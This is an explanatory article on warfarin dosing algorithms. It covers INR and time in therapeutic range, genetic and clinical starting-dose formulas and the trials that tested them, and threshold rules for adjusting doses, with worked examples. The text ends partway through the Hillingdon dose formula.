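# Warfarin dosing algorithms: automated dose decisions, their accuracy and clinicians' trust in them

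## Warfarin, the INR test and the decision to be automated

Warfarin is an oral anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot more slowly. Doctors prescribe it to people at risk of clots that can cause a stroke, lodge in the lungs or jam a mechanical heart valve. The right dose varies between patients and can change within months for the same patient. Staff therefore test the patient's blood at intervals throughout treatment and keep or change the dose based on the result. A warfarin dosing algorithm is a procedure that turns this result, with other facts about the patient, into a dose. Software has run these procedures for decades, so warfarin is a good case for testing the claim that clinicians will let a machine make a clinical decision. How much they have handed over depends on which decision the software makes and who reviews the dose before it reaches the patient.

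### What warfarin does, and why doses differ

The liver needs vitamin K to make four of the proteins that clot blood, factors II, VII, IX and X. Warfarin blocks VKORC1, the enzyme that keeps vitamin K in usable form. According to StatPearls (2026), a clinical reference work, the store of usable vitamin K then runs down and the liver makes less active clotting factor. Warfarin starts to act after 24 to 72 hours and generally reaches its full effect five to seven days after the first dose. A blood test taken two days after a dose change therefore still largely reflects the old dose, and anyone who adjusts the dose again right away risks correcting the same problem twice.

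Warfarin dosing errors in either direction do harm, so neither rounding up nor rounding down is a safe default. *Prosthetic Heart Valves*, a review of valve design, puts the rate of major embolism (a clot that breaks loose and blocks a vessel) in people with mechanical valves at 4 per 100 patient-years without treatment, 2.2 on antiplatelet drugs and 1 on warfarin. Part of that protection is lost if the warfarin dose is too low. Too much warfarin causes bleeding, at worst inside the skull, and the risk rises steeply once the blood test shows strong over-treatment. Fülöp, Tóth and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Warfarin Therapy*, cite yearly rates of major bleeding from 0.4% to 7.2%, a range too wide to be much use in predicting the rate at any one clinic.

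The dose patients need varies widely, partly for genetic reasons. Among 96 Saudi patients with mechanical valves and the same target INR, daily doses ranged from 1 mg to 18 mg, according to *The impact of CYP2C9, VKORC1, and CYP4F2 polymorphisms on warfarin dose requirement*. The liver enzyme CYP2C9 clears the more potent of warfarin's two mirror-image forms. StatPearls reports that people with one reduced-function copy of the CYP2C9 gene clear that form about 37% more slowly, and people with two may clear it 70% more slowly. Variants of the VKORC1 gene change how sensitive the drug's target is to warfarin. Fülöp and colleagues estimate that the two genes together account for about 40–50% of the differences in dose, and the frequency of the variants differs between populations: average daily needs are about 5.7 mg in African Americans, 5.1 mg in Europeans and 3.4 mg in Asians.

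Age, body weight, other medicines and diet also affect the dose a patient needs. Some of these change during treatment, so even a perfect prediction of the dose on day one would become outdated. A course of antibiotics can strengthen warfarin's effect within days, while eating more spinach or kale, which are rich in vitamin K, weakens it.

### Who still takes warfarin

Direct oral anticoagulants (DOACs) such as apixaban and rivaroxaban each block one activated clotting factor. Patients take mostly fixed doses and need no routine clotting test. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, DOACs protect at least as well as warfarin and cause less bleeding in the skull, and they have displaced warfarin for this condition. The number of Americans taking warfarin fell from 3.8 million in 2014 (70% of everyone on an oral anticoagulant) to 2.2 million in 2020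 (29%), according to *Trends in Oral Anticoagulant Use and Individual Expenditures Across the United States*. ClinCalc's *Warfarin*, which draws on the same national survey, has an estimate of 1.37 million for 2023.

The same decline has occurred in England. Hospital use of vitamin K antagonists, the class that includes warfarin, roughly halved between January 2019 and January 2025, according to Speed (2025), *Measuring anticoagulant use in secondary care using OpenPrescribing Hospitals*. Among patients audited by community pharmacies, the share on these drugs fell from 23.0% in 2021/22 to 16.0% in 2023/24, The Pharmaceutical Journal reported in *Pharmacists made 150,000 patient interventions during anticoagulant safety audits, report finds*.

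People with mechanical heart valves are the clearest group who cannot switch from warfarin to DOACs. *Warfarin After Seven Decades* (Leite, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts to replace warfarin in these patients. A trial of dabigatran ended early because patients on it had more clots and more bleeding than patients on warfarin. A later trial gave apixaban or warfarin to 863 people with the On-X valve, a mechanical aortic valve. *Apixaban, Warfarin, and On-X Mechanical Aortic Valves* reports clotting events at 4.2% per patient-year on apixaban and 1.3% on warfarin, and the investigators stopped that trial early too. The European Society of Cardiology's 2025 guidelines therefore advise lifelong vitamin K antagonists for people with mechanical valves and rule out DOACs.

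Leite and colleagues also prefer the older class for atrial fibrillation with significant narrowing of the mitral valve from rheumatic disease, and for high-risk antiphospholipid syndrome, an immune disorder that causes clots. The reviews disagree about kidney failure. Fülöp and colleagues list severe kidney disease among the conditions for which warfarin remains the best choice. Leite and colleagues argue that kidney failure alone is no reason to choose warfarin, because trials in dialysis patients are too limited to show which drug is better, or whether to give one at all. Leite and colleagues' position fits the evidence better. Other patients stay on warfarin because DOACs are unaffordable where they live, although treatment with the cheaper tablets still requires a laboratory and a clinic.

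This shift matters when reading research on dosing software, much of which concerns atrial fibrillation. *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning* (Petch, Nelson and colleagues, 2024), for example, used data on 28,232 patients from four large trials. All four trials excluded people with mechanical valves or rheumatic mitral stenosis, who will still need warfarin when most other patients have stopped taking it.

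### The INR and the therapeutic range

The test behind every dose is the prothrombin time: the number of seconds a blood sample takes to clot after a laboratory adds a reagent called thromboplastin. Batches of reagent differ in strength, so the raw seconds from two laboratories do not compare. The international normalised ratio (INR) corrects for this:

INR = (patient's prothrombin time ÷ normal prothrombin time)^ISI

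The exponent is the reagent's international sensitivity index. If a patient's sample clots in 24 seconds and a normal one in 12, the INR is 2.0 with a reagent whose index is 1.0, and 2.3 with one whose index is 1.2. The common explanation that an INR of 2 means blood takes twice as long to clot is exact only when the index is 1.0. A healthy person who takes no anticoagulant has an INR of about 1.

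The therapeutic range is the span of INR values that a clinician aims for in a given patient. For most people on warfarin it is 2.0 to 3.0, and for a mechanical valve in the mitral position StatPearls gives 2.5 to 3.5. Ranges also depend on the make of valve and on the country. Some patients with the On-X aortic valve have a target of 1.5 to 2.0, and *Major Bleeding and Thromboembolic Events with the On-X Mechanical Aortic Valve Prosthesis* describes a trial in which this target reduced bleeding without increasing clots. In China, clinicians following national guidance aim for 1.5 to 2.5 for mechanical valves, as in *Anticoagulation Quality of Warfarin and the Role of Physician–Pharmacist Collaborative Clinics*. An INR of 2.2 after a mitral valve replacement is therefore on target under the Chinese guidance but calls for a higher dose where the range is 2.5 to 3.5. Dosing software cannot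 work out the range from the blood test, so a person has to choose it and enter it correctly.

### Time in therapeutic range

One INR shows how a patient stands on one day. To judge months of treatment, clinics and researchers use time in therapeutic range (TTR), the share of days on which the patient's INR lay within the range. Nobody tests daily at home, so the days between tests need an estimate. Rosendaal and colleagues proposed in 1993 to draw a straight line between consecutive results. If the INR is A on one test and B on another n days later, the estimate for day t is:

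INR(t) = A + (B − A) × t ÷ n

Suppose a patient with a target range of 2.0 to 3.0 has an INR of 1.8 on day 0 and 2.6 on day 20. If the INR rises in a straight line between the tests, it increases by 0.04 a day, reaches 2.0 on day 5 and stays in range for the remaining 15 days. The patient's time in therapeutic range (TTR) is therefore 15 of 20 days, or 75%. Counting tests instead of days would give 50%, because one of the two results was in range.

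The straight line between tests is an estimate, and it can overstate the time a patient spends in range. A patient whose INR goes from 1.5 to 3.5 over 20 days is counted as in range for ten of them, even though neither test was. The estimate becomes less reliable as the gap between tests widens, so researchers limit the gap they will accept. The limit is 84 days in *An observational study of international normalized ratio control according to NICE criteria* and 56 days in *Anticoagulation control among patients on vitamin K antagonists in nine countries*, which covers clinics in sub-Saharan Africa. Both papers treat a TTR below 65% as poor control.

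Siddiqui, DeRemer and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in the Calculation of Time in Therapeutic Range*, compared several ways of calculating TTR for 612 patients at one American clinic over 21 weeks. Rosendaal's method and the share of tests in range gave similar averages, 55.1% and 56.5%, but the two figures often differed widely for individual patients (the standard deviation of the difference was 24.5 percentage points). Counting only each patient's last test gave 66.0%. Treating tests within 0.5 of the range as in range raised the share of in-range tests to 85.7%. TTRs from different trials are therefore comparable only if both teams calculated them the same way.

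The measure also counts a day at INR 3.1 the same as a day at INR 8. This matters for software in particular, because a program could raise the average by correcting many small deviations and still miss the rare extreme value that puts a patient in hospital.

### Four decisions in one treatment

"Dosing warfarin" covers four decisions, and they call for different information.

Somebody has to choose the first dose before the patient has shown any response to warfarin. Traditionally, everyone starts on 5 mg a day; formulas that use age, weight or genes are meant to improve on this. Once INR results come in, the task is to adjust the dose. Petch and colleagues describe this as a chain in which each step keeps the weekly dose or changes it by some percentage, and the effect shows only at the next test. A rule can be as simple as raising the dose by 10% when the INR is a little low.

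The decision also includes the date of the next test, which determines how long a wrong dose can go on acting before anyone notices. StatPearls gives an interval of about four weeks for a stable patient, daily tests in hospital, and earlier checks after an out-of-range result or a change in interacting medicines.

An INR above 5 carries a much higher risk of bleeding and calls for more than a dose change. Staff stop warfarin, may give vitamin K, and for serious bleeding may add concentrated clotting factors. They need to know whether the patient is bleeding, which an INR can't show, and whether the result is real. In the clinic that Siddiqui and colleagues studied, staff repeated every out-of-range finger-prick test on blood from a vein before changing the dose. Petch and colleagues did not intend their model for dangerous INRs or first doses. They ended each patient's record at any stroke,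 major bleed or hospital admission, because the model was meant for routine care in the community.

### Four degrees of automation

For any of these decisions, software can take a smaller or larger part.

1. The software calculates on request. A clinician enters the data, reads the result and does with it as he or she likes.
2. The software suggests a dose after each test, and a clinician confirms or changes it before the patient receives it.
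3. The software issues routine doses directly to patients and refers exceptions, such as an INR above a set limit, to a clinician.
4. The software issues every dose.

Calculation on request and confirmed suggestions are both forms of computer-assisted dosing. In fully automated dosing, the dose reaches the patient without a clinician reviewing it first. This includes all doses at the fourth degree and routine doses at the third. Petch and colleagues offer their model as decision support, which is the second degree. One clinic can use several degrees at once. For example, the program might book the next test by itself, while a nurse confirms the dose and a doctor takes over if the INR comes back at 8.

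At the third degree, safety depends largely on the rule for referral. If the limit is INR 5, a result of 4.9 is not referred. The program also cannot act on data it does not have, so a patient who started an antibiotic last week is treated as routine until someone records the drug. Self-management is hard to place in this scheme, because a patient who reads a suggested dose and decides whether to take it is a reviewer but not a clinician. The ESC advises self-management for selected, trained patients.

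Records can look the same whether a clinician accepted a dose unchanged or no clinician reviewed it, because in both cases the suggested dose equals the issued one. Suppose software proposes 1,000 doses and 800 are issued as proposed. In a clinic where a nurse confirms each dose, a nurse agreed to all 800, some after a careful look at the patient's history and others after a quick click. If the software issues routine doses itself, many of the 800 were issued without human review. Telling the two clinics apart requires knowing how the work is organised, and preferably how long staff spent on each case.

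A doctor's dose can match an algorithm's recommendation even if the doctor never saw it. Petch and colleagues compared the doses that trial doctors had given years earlier with the doses their model would have recommended, and they call the degree of match algorithm-consistent dosing. The model did not exist when those doctors chose their doses, so high consistency is evidence about the quality of its advice but not evidence that anyone trusted it.

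Most warfarin algorithms consist of rules written by experts, of the form "if the INR lies between these values, change the dose by this much". They count as artificial intelligence in the older sense of a program that applies expert knowledge to a task of judgement, like the expert systems of the 1970s, but not in the narrower sense now common, which requires the program to have learned its behaviour from data. The difference affects what it means to trust an algorithm. A nurse can work through a threshold rule by hand and see why the dose went up by 10%, but with a learned model, the nurse usually has only the suggestion and the model's track record to go on.

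## Calculating the first dose

A starting-dose algorithm predicts a dose for the individual patient, replacing the usual 5 mg a day. To build one, researchers collect records of patients on a stable dose that keeps their INR in range, then fit an equation that estimates that dose from age, body size, other medicines and sometimes genes. The equation can then predict a dose for someone who has never taken warfarin.

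### What the two genes do

The form of warfarin that the enzyme CYP2C9 clears is three to five times as potent as its mirror image, according to Johnson, Caudle and colleagues (2016), in *Supplement to Clinical Pharmacogenetics Implementation Consortium (CPIC) Guidelines for Pharmacogenetics-guided Warfarin dosing*. Version 1 of the CYP2C9 gene is the ordinary one, and versions 2 and 3 are the common slow ones. Everyone has two copies of the gene, so a laboratory reports a patient's result as a pair, such as 1/1 or 1/3. In test-tube experiments the version 2 enzyme works at about half the top speed of version 1, and two copies of version 3 leave almost no activity. A patient who clears warfarin slowly builds up more of it from the same tablets and needs a lower dose.

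At one position in the gene for VKORC1, warfarin's target, each copy has either the letter G or the letter A. People with the A version are more sensitive to warfarin, so a smaller dose has the same effect. In *Use of pharmacogenetic and clinical factors to predict the therapeutic dose* (2008), Brian Gage's research group found that each A copy of VKORC1 lowered the required dose by 28%, each version 3 copy of the CYP2C9 gene by 33% and each version 2 copy by 19%.

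Knowing one gene is not enough to set a dose. In *Contribution of age, body size, and CYP2C9 genotype to anticoagulant response*, patients with two ordinary copies of CYP2C9 needed an average of 4.06 mg a day, and patients with one copy of version 3 needed 2.70 mg. The standard deviation within each group was well over 1 mg, so the two groups' doses overlapped heavily.

### The Consortium's formula and a worked patient

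The International Warfarin Pharmacogenetics Consortium pooled records from 22 research groups in 11 countries, as *Pharmacogenetic studies with oral anticoagulants* describes. In *Estimation of the warfarin dose with clinical and pharmacogenetic data* (2009), its members used 4,043 patients to build two formulas, one from clinical facts alone and one that adds the genes. Johnson and colleagues reprint the genetic formula. It starts from 5.6044 and adds or subtracts an amount for each fact about the patient:

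| Fact about the patient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Age | −0.2614 per decade |
| Height | +0.0087 per cm |
| Weight | +0.0128 per kg |
| VKORC1 A/G | −0.8677 |
| VKORC1 A/A | −1.6974 |
| VKORC1 unknown | −0.4854 |
| CYP2C9 1/2 | −0.5211 |
| CYP2C9 1/3 | −0.9357 |
| CYP2C9 2/2 | −1.0616 |
| CYP2C9 2/3 | −1.9206 |
| CYP2C9 3/3 | −2.3312 |
| CYP2C9 unknown | −0.2188 |
| Asian | −0.1092 |
| Black or African American | −0.2760 |
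| Race missing or mixed | −0.1032 |
| Takes an enzyme inducer | +1.1816 |
| Takes amiodarone | −0.5503 |

The total is the square root of the weekly dose in milligrams, so the last step is to square it. Enzyme inducers, such as rifampicin and carbamazepine, make the liver clear warfarin faster. Amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, makes the liver clear it more slowly. Johnson and colleagues warn that such formulas cover only some of the important drug interactions, so a prescriber still has to check the patient's other medicines.

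An example patient is a 70-year-old white woman with atrial fibrillation who is 165 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and takes no drugs that interact with warfarin. Her genotype is A/G for VKORC1 and *1/*3 for CYP2C9.

5.6044 − (0.2614 × 7) + (0.0087 × 165) + (0.0128 × 70) − 0.8677 − 0.9357 = 4.3027

4.3027² = 18.5 mg a week, or about 2.6 mg a day

The customary 5 mg a day comes to 35 mg a week, almost twice as much.

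A clinical formula has to do without the two gene terms. Gage's group published one alongside its own genetic formula in 2008, and GlobalRPH, a website of medical calculators, reproduces it:

daily dose in mg = exp(0.613 + 0.425 × body surface area − 0.0075 × age + 0.156 if African American + 0.216 × target INR − 0.257 if on amiodarone + 0.108 if a smoker + 0.0784 if treated for a clot in a deep vein or the lungs)

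This formula predicts the logarithm of the dose, so the last step is to take the exponential, not the square. The woman's height and weight give her a body surface area of 1.77 m². If she does not smoke and her target INR is 2.5, the sum in the brackets is 1.380 and the dose is 3.98 mg a day, or 27.8 mg a week. The next table compares this dose with those from the two genetic formulas, for her and for two women who differ from her only in their genes.

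| VKORC1 and CYP2C9 | Consortium, genetic (mg a week) | Gage 2008, genetic (mg a week) | Gage 2008, clinical (mg a week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G/G and 1/1 | 37.3 | 39.3 | 27.8 |
| A/G and 1/1 | 27.4 | 28.4 | 27.8 |
| A/G and 1/3 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 27.8 |

The two genetic formulas were developed by different teams, and their doses differ by at most 2 mg a week. The clinical formula gives all three women the same dose. If the Consortium's predictions are accurate, that dose is 25% too low for the first woman, about right for the second and 50% too high for the third.

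### From the weekly dose to the first tablets

The predicted dose is the one the patient will need once treatment has settled. Warfarin takes days to build up in the body, so some clinics give larger doses at the start. Johnson and colleagues print the method from EU-PACT, a European trial, which adapts these loading doses to the CYP2C9 gene. Simplified, the average dose over the first three days is:

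loading dose = daily maintenance dose ÷ (1 − e^(−72k))

Here k is the fraction of the drug that the body clears per hour, and 72 is the number of hours in three days. For a 1/1 patient k is 0.0189, so half the drug is gone after about 37 hours. For a 1/3 patient k is 0.0132, and this takes about 53 hours. The method then tapers the dose over three days. The woman in the example would take about 5.1 mg, 4.3 mg and 3.5 mg before reaching a maintenance dose of 2.6 mg. Her first dose is almost the same as the customary 5 mg, so the benefit of the genetic prediction begins on the second day.

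By day four or five an INR is available, and some teams use a second formula to revise the predicted dose. The revision formula that Johnson and colleagues reprint still includes genetic information but adds the new INR and the doses already taken. It predicts a lower dose when the early INR is higher.

### How close the predictions come

The Consortium tested its formulas on 1,009 further patients and counted a prediction as accurate if it fell within 20% of the patient's settled dose. Genetic information clearly improved predictions for patients who needed low or high doses, but most of those predictions were still inaccurate. Among patients who needed 21 mg a week or less, the genetic formula was accurate for 49.4% and the clinical one for 33.3%. Among those who needed 49 mg or more, the figures were 24.8% and 7.2%. Together, these two groups made up 46.2% of the patients, and a standard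 dose suits them least.

Gage's 2008 formulas show a similar gap. The genetic one explained 53–54% of the variation in dose and the clinical one 17–22%.

In all these tests, researchers left out patients whose INR never settled, because those patients have no correct dose to compare with a prediction. They therefore tested the formulas only on people who were easier to dose. Clinicians also soon start to correct the dose from blood tests, however they chose the first one. A closer prediction therefore doesn't necessarily lead to better treatment, and only trials can show whether patients benefit.

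### Three trials

*A Pharmacogenetic versus a Clinical Algorithm for Warfarin Dosing* (Kimmel, French and colleagues, 2013) reports the COAG trial, which randomly assigned 1,015 patients at 18 American centres to a genetic or a clinical dosing formula for the first five days. Capsules hid the tablets, so neither patients nor clinicians knew the dose for four weeks. After day five, both groups had the same percentage dose adjustments for the same INR, and overrides were rare. Time in therapeutic range up to day 28 was 45.2% with the genetic formula and 45.4% with the clinical one. The genetic formula brought no gain even among patients for whom the two formulas differed by 1 mg a day or more. Black patients spent less time in range with the genetic formula (35.2% against 43.5%). Other patients spent slightly more (48.8% against 46.1%), though chance could explain that difference.

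In the EU-PACT trial, reported in *A randomized trial of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin* (Pirmohamed, Burnside and colleagues, 2013), 227 patients received doses from genetic formulas for five days and 228 received a standard three-day loading regimen. Both groups then received routine care. Over 12 weeks, time in range was 67.4% in the genetic group and 60.3% in the control group, a difference of 7.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 10.6). The genetic group also reached a therapeutic INR sooner, after a median of 21 days instead of 29, and had fewer INRs of 4 or more.

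*Effect of Genotype-Guided Warfarin Dosing on Clinical Events and Anticoagulation Control* (Gage, Bass and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest of the three trials, GIFT, in 1,650 people aged 65 or over who were having a hip or knee replaced. For the first 11 days, a web program calculated doses from clinical facts for 819 of them. For the other 831 it also used four gene variants, including one in a third gene, CYP4F2, according to G2 Intelligence's *New Evidence Shows Genotype-Guided Warfarin Dosing Beneficial*. The investigators measured the share of patients who had a major bleed, an INR of 4 or more or a clot in a vein, or who died. Genetic dosing lowered this share by almost 4 percentage points, mainly because fewer patients had a high INR, according to The Hospitalist's *Questions of practicality remain*. Kaplan and McCabe (2018) point out in *Use of Genotype-Guided Warfarin for Anticoagulation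 Control* that the fall in major clinical events alone was not statistically significant. GIFT is therefore good evidence that genetic dosing prevents some high INRs, but weak evidence that it prevents bleeding or clots.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between COAG and EU-PACT comes from what each team compared. In COAG, both groups were dosed by formula and only one formula included genes, so the result measures what the genes add. In EU-PACT, only one group had a formula, and it used age, body size and amiodarone use as well as genes, so part of the 7-point gain may be due to the clinical factors. Kimmel (2015) draws the same distinction in *Warfarin pharmacogenomics*. EU-PACT supports using a formula with genes rather than a nearly fixed starting dose, but it cannot show that the genetic test was necessary.

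This explanation does not cover GIFT, where the control group had a clinical formula too. In MDedge's *Genetically guided warfarin dosing can lower AE risk*, Gage said this formula was probably better than ordinary practice, which would have made a benefit harder to find. But GIFT's program used genetic data for 11 days, compared with five in COAG, and included an additional gene. GIFT's investigators also counted high INRs and clinical events, while COAG's measured average time in range, which can hide a change in the extremes. The difference in measures cannot fully explain the trials' different results, since INRs of 4 or more were about equally common in COAG's two groups (19% and 18%).

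The trials also differed in their patients' race. In GIFT, 91.1% were white, and in EU-PACT nearly 99% were, according to the American College of Cardiology's *European Pharmacogenetics of Anticoagulant Therapy–Warfarin* (2014). In COAG, 27% were Black, and their results lowered the genetic group's average. Among COAG's other patients, the estimated gain was 2.8 points (confidence interval −1.0 to 6.6), which is consistent with a modest benefit or none.

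A common but weaker criticism of COAG is that only 45% of the genetic group had their genetic result before the first dose, so the others began on the clinical formula. But 94% had a result before the second dose, and Kimmel and colleagues calculated that the delay changed the average dose over the first three days by only 0.1 mg a day.

The early advantage of genetic dosing can also fade. *A Randomized Trial of Genotype-Guided Dosing of Acenocoumarol and Phenprocoumon* (2013) tested two drugs related to warfarin. Over the first four weeks, patients spent 52.8% of the time in the target range with genetic dosing and 47.5% without it, but over 12 weeks the difference was not significant. One would expect this if blood tests gradually correct a poor starting dose. Together, the trials suggest that a formula improves on a standard dose, and that adding genetic data to a good clinical formula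 brings a smaller and less certain gain.

### Genetic dosing in ordinary clinics

*Implementation of genotype-guided dosing of warfarin with point-of-care genetic testing* (Jorgensen, Prince and colleagues, 2019) describes the use of the EU-PACT method in three anticoagulation clinics in north-west England. A nurse swabbed the patient's cheek, a machine genotyped the sample in about 45 minutes, and the nurse typed the result into a web calculator. The calculator gave the doses for days one to three and, after another INR test, for days four and five. From day six, staff chose the dose as usual.

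Time in range over 12 weeks was 62.74% for the 119 patients in these clinics, compared with 55.25% for a group that combined 93 patients at three similar clinics with 640 others in the region, whose data came from routine records. The difference was 7.5 points, or 7.9 when the comparison included only the 93 patients. Two of the 119 had an INR of 4 or more in the first week, compared with ten of the 93.

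The gain matches EU-PACT's, but these patients were not randomized. Atrial fibrillation was the reason for treatment in 93% of the genetic group and 60% of the 93 controls, which could itself affect INR control. As in EU-PACT, the controls had ordinary dosing, so the study cannot separate the effect of the genetic data from that of the formula.

More than nine in ten patients rated each part of the service acceptable or very acceptable. Staff had more doubts. Of the 12 nurses and one healthcare assistant who filled in a questionnaire, only three agreed that genetic dosing had been worth doing to improve patients' doses, while seven were neutral and three disagreed. Eight said the timing did not fit well with the running of the clinic, since each patient had to wait for the test and then see a nurse again. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that patients and staff viewed the approach very positively,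 but this is too generous a reading of the staff responses. Staff were confident about taking the swabs and using the calculator, but much less convinced that the result justified the disruption.

The machine also reported the wrong genotype for two patients. It tests each sample twice and should report no result when the two readings disagree. These patients' readings disagreed, but a software fault, which the manufacturer later corrected, made the machine report CYP2C9 1/3 instead of the correct 1/1. In the Consortium's formula, this one wrong input would cut the dose of the second woman in the table above by about a third, from 27.4 to 18.5 mg a week.

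### Race terms and the population behind a formula

The term for African American patients raises the dose by about 17% in Gage's clinical formula but lowers it by about 9% (a coefficient of −0.0901) in the genetic formula from the same paper. Without a genetic test, race is a rough substitute for VKORC1, since the A version is less common among African Americans and their average dose is higher. Once the formula includes the VKORC1 result, the race term only accounts for whatever the test missed.

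The genetic tests in COAG covered only versions 2 and 3 of CYP2C9. Johnson and colleagues list four other slow versions (5, 6, 8 and 11) that occur mostly in people of African ancestry. If a laboratory does not test for version 8, it will report that version as an ordinary copy, and the formula will predict too high a dose. This could explain why Black patients in COAG's genetic group were more likely to have an INR above the range, although Kimmel and colleagues did not test that explanation directly. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the usual variants in CYP2C9, VKORC1 and CYP4F2 explain about 35% of the variation in dose among white patients and about 10% among African Americans.

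A race term cannot correct this, because it applies a group's average to every member of the group. It lowers the dose for a Black patient who has none of the slow versions, and doesn't lower it nearly enough for one who has two. Testing for the missing versions would address the problem directly. Where no genetic test is available, removing the race term from a clinical formula also has a drawback, because the predictions then move towards the average of the largest group in the data. White patients are the largest group in the Consortium's records, making up 57% of the 4,798 patients with complete data, compared with 24% who are Asian, according to *Comparison of Nine Statistical Model Based Warfarin Pharmacogenetic Dosing Algorithms*.

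Another remedy is to build a formula from local patients. The War-PATH team did this with 364 Black patients in Uganda and South Africa, using age, weight, target INR range and HIV status. In *Stable warfarin dose prediction in sub‐Saharan African patients*, Asiimwe, Blockman and colleagues (2021) then compared the formula's predictions with the settled doses of 270 new patients, without using it to dose anyone. The formula came within 20% of the settled dose for 43.3% of these patients, while a fixed dose of 35 mg a week came that close for 50.4%. The difference of 7 points was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −15.4 to 1.4), so the formula may be no worse than the fixed dose, but the study did not show that it was better.

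The fixed dose was hard to improve on in this group because the median settled dose was also 35 mg a week. Asiimwe and colleagues regard the formula as validated and argue that it should help the minority who need unusual doses, but there was little sign of this in the new patients. They counted a patient as at risk if the settled dose was at least 40% above or below the predicted one. By this measure, 69.3% of patients were not at risk with the formula, compared with 68.9% with the fixed dose. The formula put fewer patients at risk of too low a dose (16.3% against 20.0%) and more at risk of too high a dose (14.4% against 11.1%). Their argument has better support in the Consortium's data, where unusual doses are more common and the formula reduced the share at risk by 12 percentage points. Local data may be necessary for an accurate formula, but local data on these four facts about each patient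 were not enough to produce one.

### What the guidelines advise

The American drug label lets prescribers decide whether to use genetic dosing. It has mentioned the two genes since 2007, and the Food and Drug Administration added a table of doses by genotype in 2010, according to *Warfarin dosing strategies evolution and its progress*. In 2009, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, decided to pay for the genetic test only within clinical trials. After the EU-PACT trial, the American College of Cardiology noted that guidelines still did not endorse genetic dosing, because most earlier trials had found no benefit.

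CPIC, an expert group that writes guidance on prescribing by genotype, is more favourable. Its 2017 guideline, which Jorgensen and colleagues cite in support of their clinics, gives detailed instructions for choosing a warfarin dose from a patient's genes. These help a doctor who already has the genetic result, but they do not settle whether every new patient should be tested.

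## Adjusting the dose after each blood test

A maintenance-dose algorithm keeps or changes the current dose each time a new INR arrives, for as long as the patient takes warfarin. For each decision, staff collect the facts, a rule turns them into a weekly dose, and staff or software convert that dose into tablets and choose a date for the next test.

### What the rule needs

The simplest rules need only the latest INR and the current weekly dose. They use weekly totals because many patients take different amounts on different days. The total has to be what the patient took, which the clinic's records may not show. Suppose a patient who should take 35 mg a week forgot two 5 mg tablets in the week before the test. Her INR is low partly because she took only 25 mg that week. If the rule raises her dose above 35 mg, the new dose will be too high once she takes every tablet again.

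Staff therefore have to question the patient as well as read the test result. According to the *Instructions for Use* for INRstar, a British dosing program, staff starting a patient on warfarin confirm at each follow-up test that the patient is still on the recorded dose, has missed no tablets and has not started, stopped or changed another medicine.

When a patient starts some medicines, the warfarin dose needs to change before the INR does. UW Health's *Warfarin Management Adult Ambulatory* (2022), an American outpatient protocol, advises staff to aim to lower the weekly dose by 25–50% over two to four weeks for amiodarone, and to raise it by 50% over two weeks for rifampicin. A rule based on the INR alone would not cut the dose for amiodarone until the INR had risen above the target range.

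### The threshold rules

Petch and colleagues compared their learned model with a set of rules that needs no computer. The rules come from RE-LY, a trial of dabigatran against warfarin in atrial fibrillation, which included a dosing algorithm for its warfarin patients, as Cardiovascular Business' *Struggling with warfarin?* reports. For a target range of 2.0 to 3.0, they are:

| INR | Change to the weekly dose |
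|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | Raise by 15% |
| 1.5 to 1.99 | Raise by 10% |
| 2.0 to 3.0 | No change |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | Cut by 10% |
| 4.0 to 4.99 | No warfarin for one day, then cut by 10% |
| Above 5.0 | No warfarin until the INR is back in range, then cut by 15% |

In the table as printed, an INR of exactly 3.0 or 4.0 fits two rows, and an INR of exactly 5.0 fits none. A nurse would hardly notice, but a programmer has to decide how the software handles these values. For 3.0, "no change" is the natural choice because the value is within the target range.

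The table leaves out age, weight and genes, which matter a great deal for the first dose, because the current dose already largely reflects them. A patient who clears warfarin slowly will be on a low dose after a few tests, so a 10% change will be small. This is why the rules use percentages rather than milligrams.

### A worked decision, down to the tablets

A patient takes one 5 mg tablet a day, or 35 mg a week, and has an INR of 1.7. The table gives a 10% rise:

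35 × 1.10 = 38.5 mg a week

With 5 mg tablets that the patient can halve, the weekly dose changes in steps of 2.5 mg, so the choice is between 37.5 and 40 mg. The nearer is 37.5 mg, taken as one tablet on six days and one and a half on the seventh. Rounding to this dose reduces the increase from 10% to 7%.

Two weeks later the INR is 3.4, and the table gives a 10% cut:

37.5 × 0.90 = 33.75 mg a week

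The calculated dose of 33.75 mg is halfway between 32.5 and 35 mg. Rounding down would cut the dose by 13%, to less than the patient was taking when the INR was 1.7. Rounding up would cut it by 7%, back to the original 35 mg. The threshold rules do not specify which way to round, but 35 mg is easier to defend.

The second INR is double the first after a 7% rise in dose, which is far more than the extra half tablet could explain. Before changing the dose again, a nurse would want to know whether the patient missed tablets before the first test or has taken an antibiotic since. If missed tablets caused the first INR of 1.7, then 35 mg was already the right dose.

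Smaller tablets reduce the rounding error. *Follow-up and management of valvular heart disease patients with prosthetic valve*, an Indian guideline, lists strengths from 1 mg to 10 mg. With some 1 mg tablets, the patient in the example could have taken 38 or 39 mg. The guideline recommends the same dose every day if possible, and similar doses otherwise. It warns against simply alternating two doses. A patient who alternates 2.5 mg and 5 mg takes 25 mg in one week and 27.5 mg in the next, an unintended 10% change.

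At higher INRs, the patient must also skip a day's dose. Cegedim Healthcare's *Warfarin Dosing Tool*, a help page for clinic software, describes a message that shows the skipped day and the new weekly dose. The software also enters a dose of zero in the patient's record, so the next person to open it can see that the dose was skipped deliberately.

### Why the steps are small

The threshold rules never change the dose by more than 15% at a time, even when the INR is far outside the range. Petch and colleagues explain that this was to avoid dramatic swings. The doctors in their trial data varied much more. When the INR was below 1.5, they left the dose unchanged in 32% of cases and raised it by more than 20% in 36%. When it was above 3.5, they left the dose unchanged in 25% of cases and cut it by more than 20% in 28%.

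Another dosing rule makes it possible to estimate how far a given step moves the INR. Rasmussen, Corell and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of computer-assisted oral anticoagulant therapy*, tested a modified version of a formula from Hillingdon Hospital in England:

new dose ÷ old dose = 1 + (0.4 + 1 ÷ (D + 5)) × ln(T ÷ A)

A is the current INR, T is the target INR and D is the number of days between the two latest tests. (The published formula lacks a closing bracket. With the bracket placed here, the dose stays the same when the INR is on target.) If the tests are 14 days apart, the part in brackets is 0.45.

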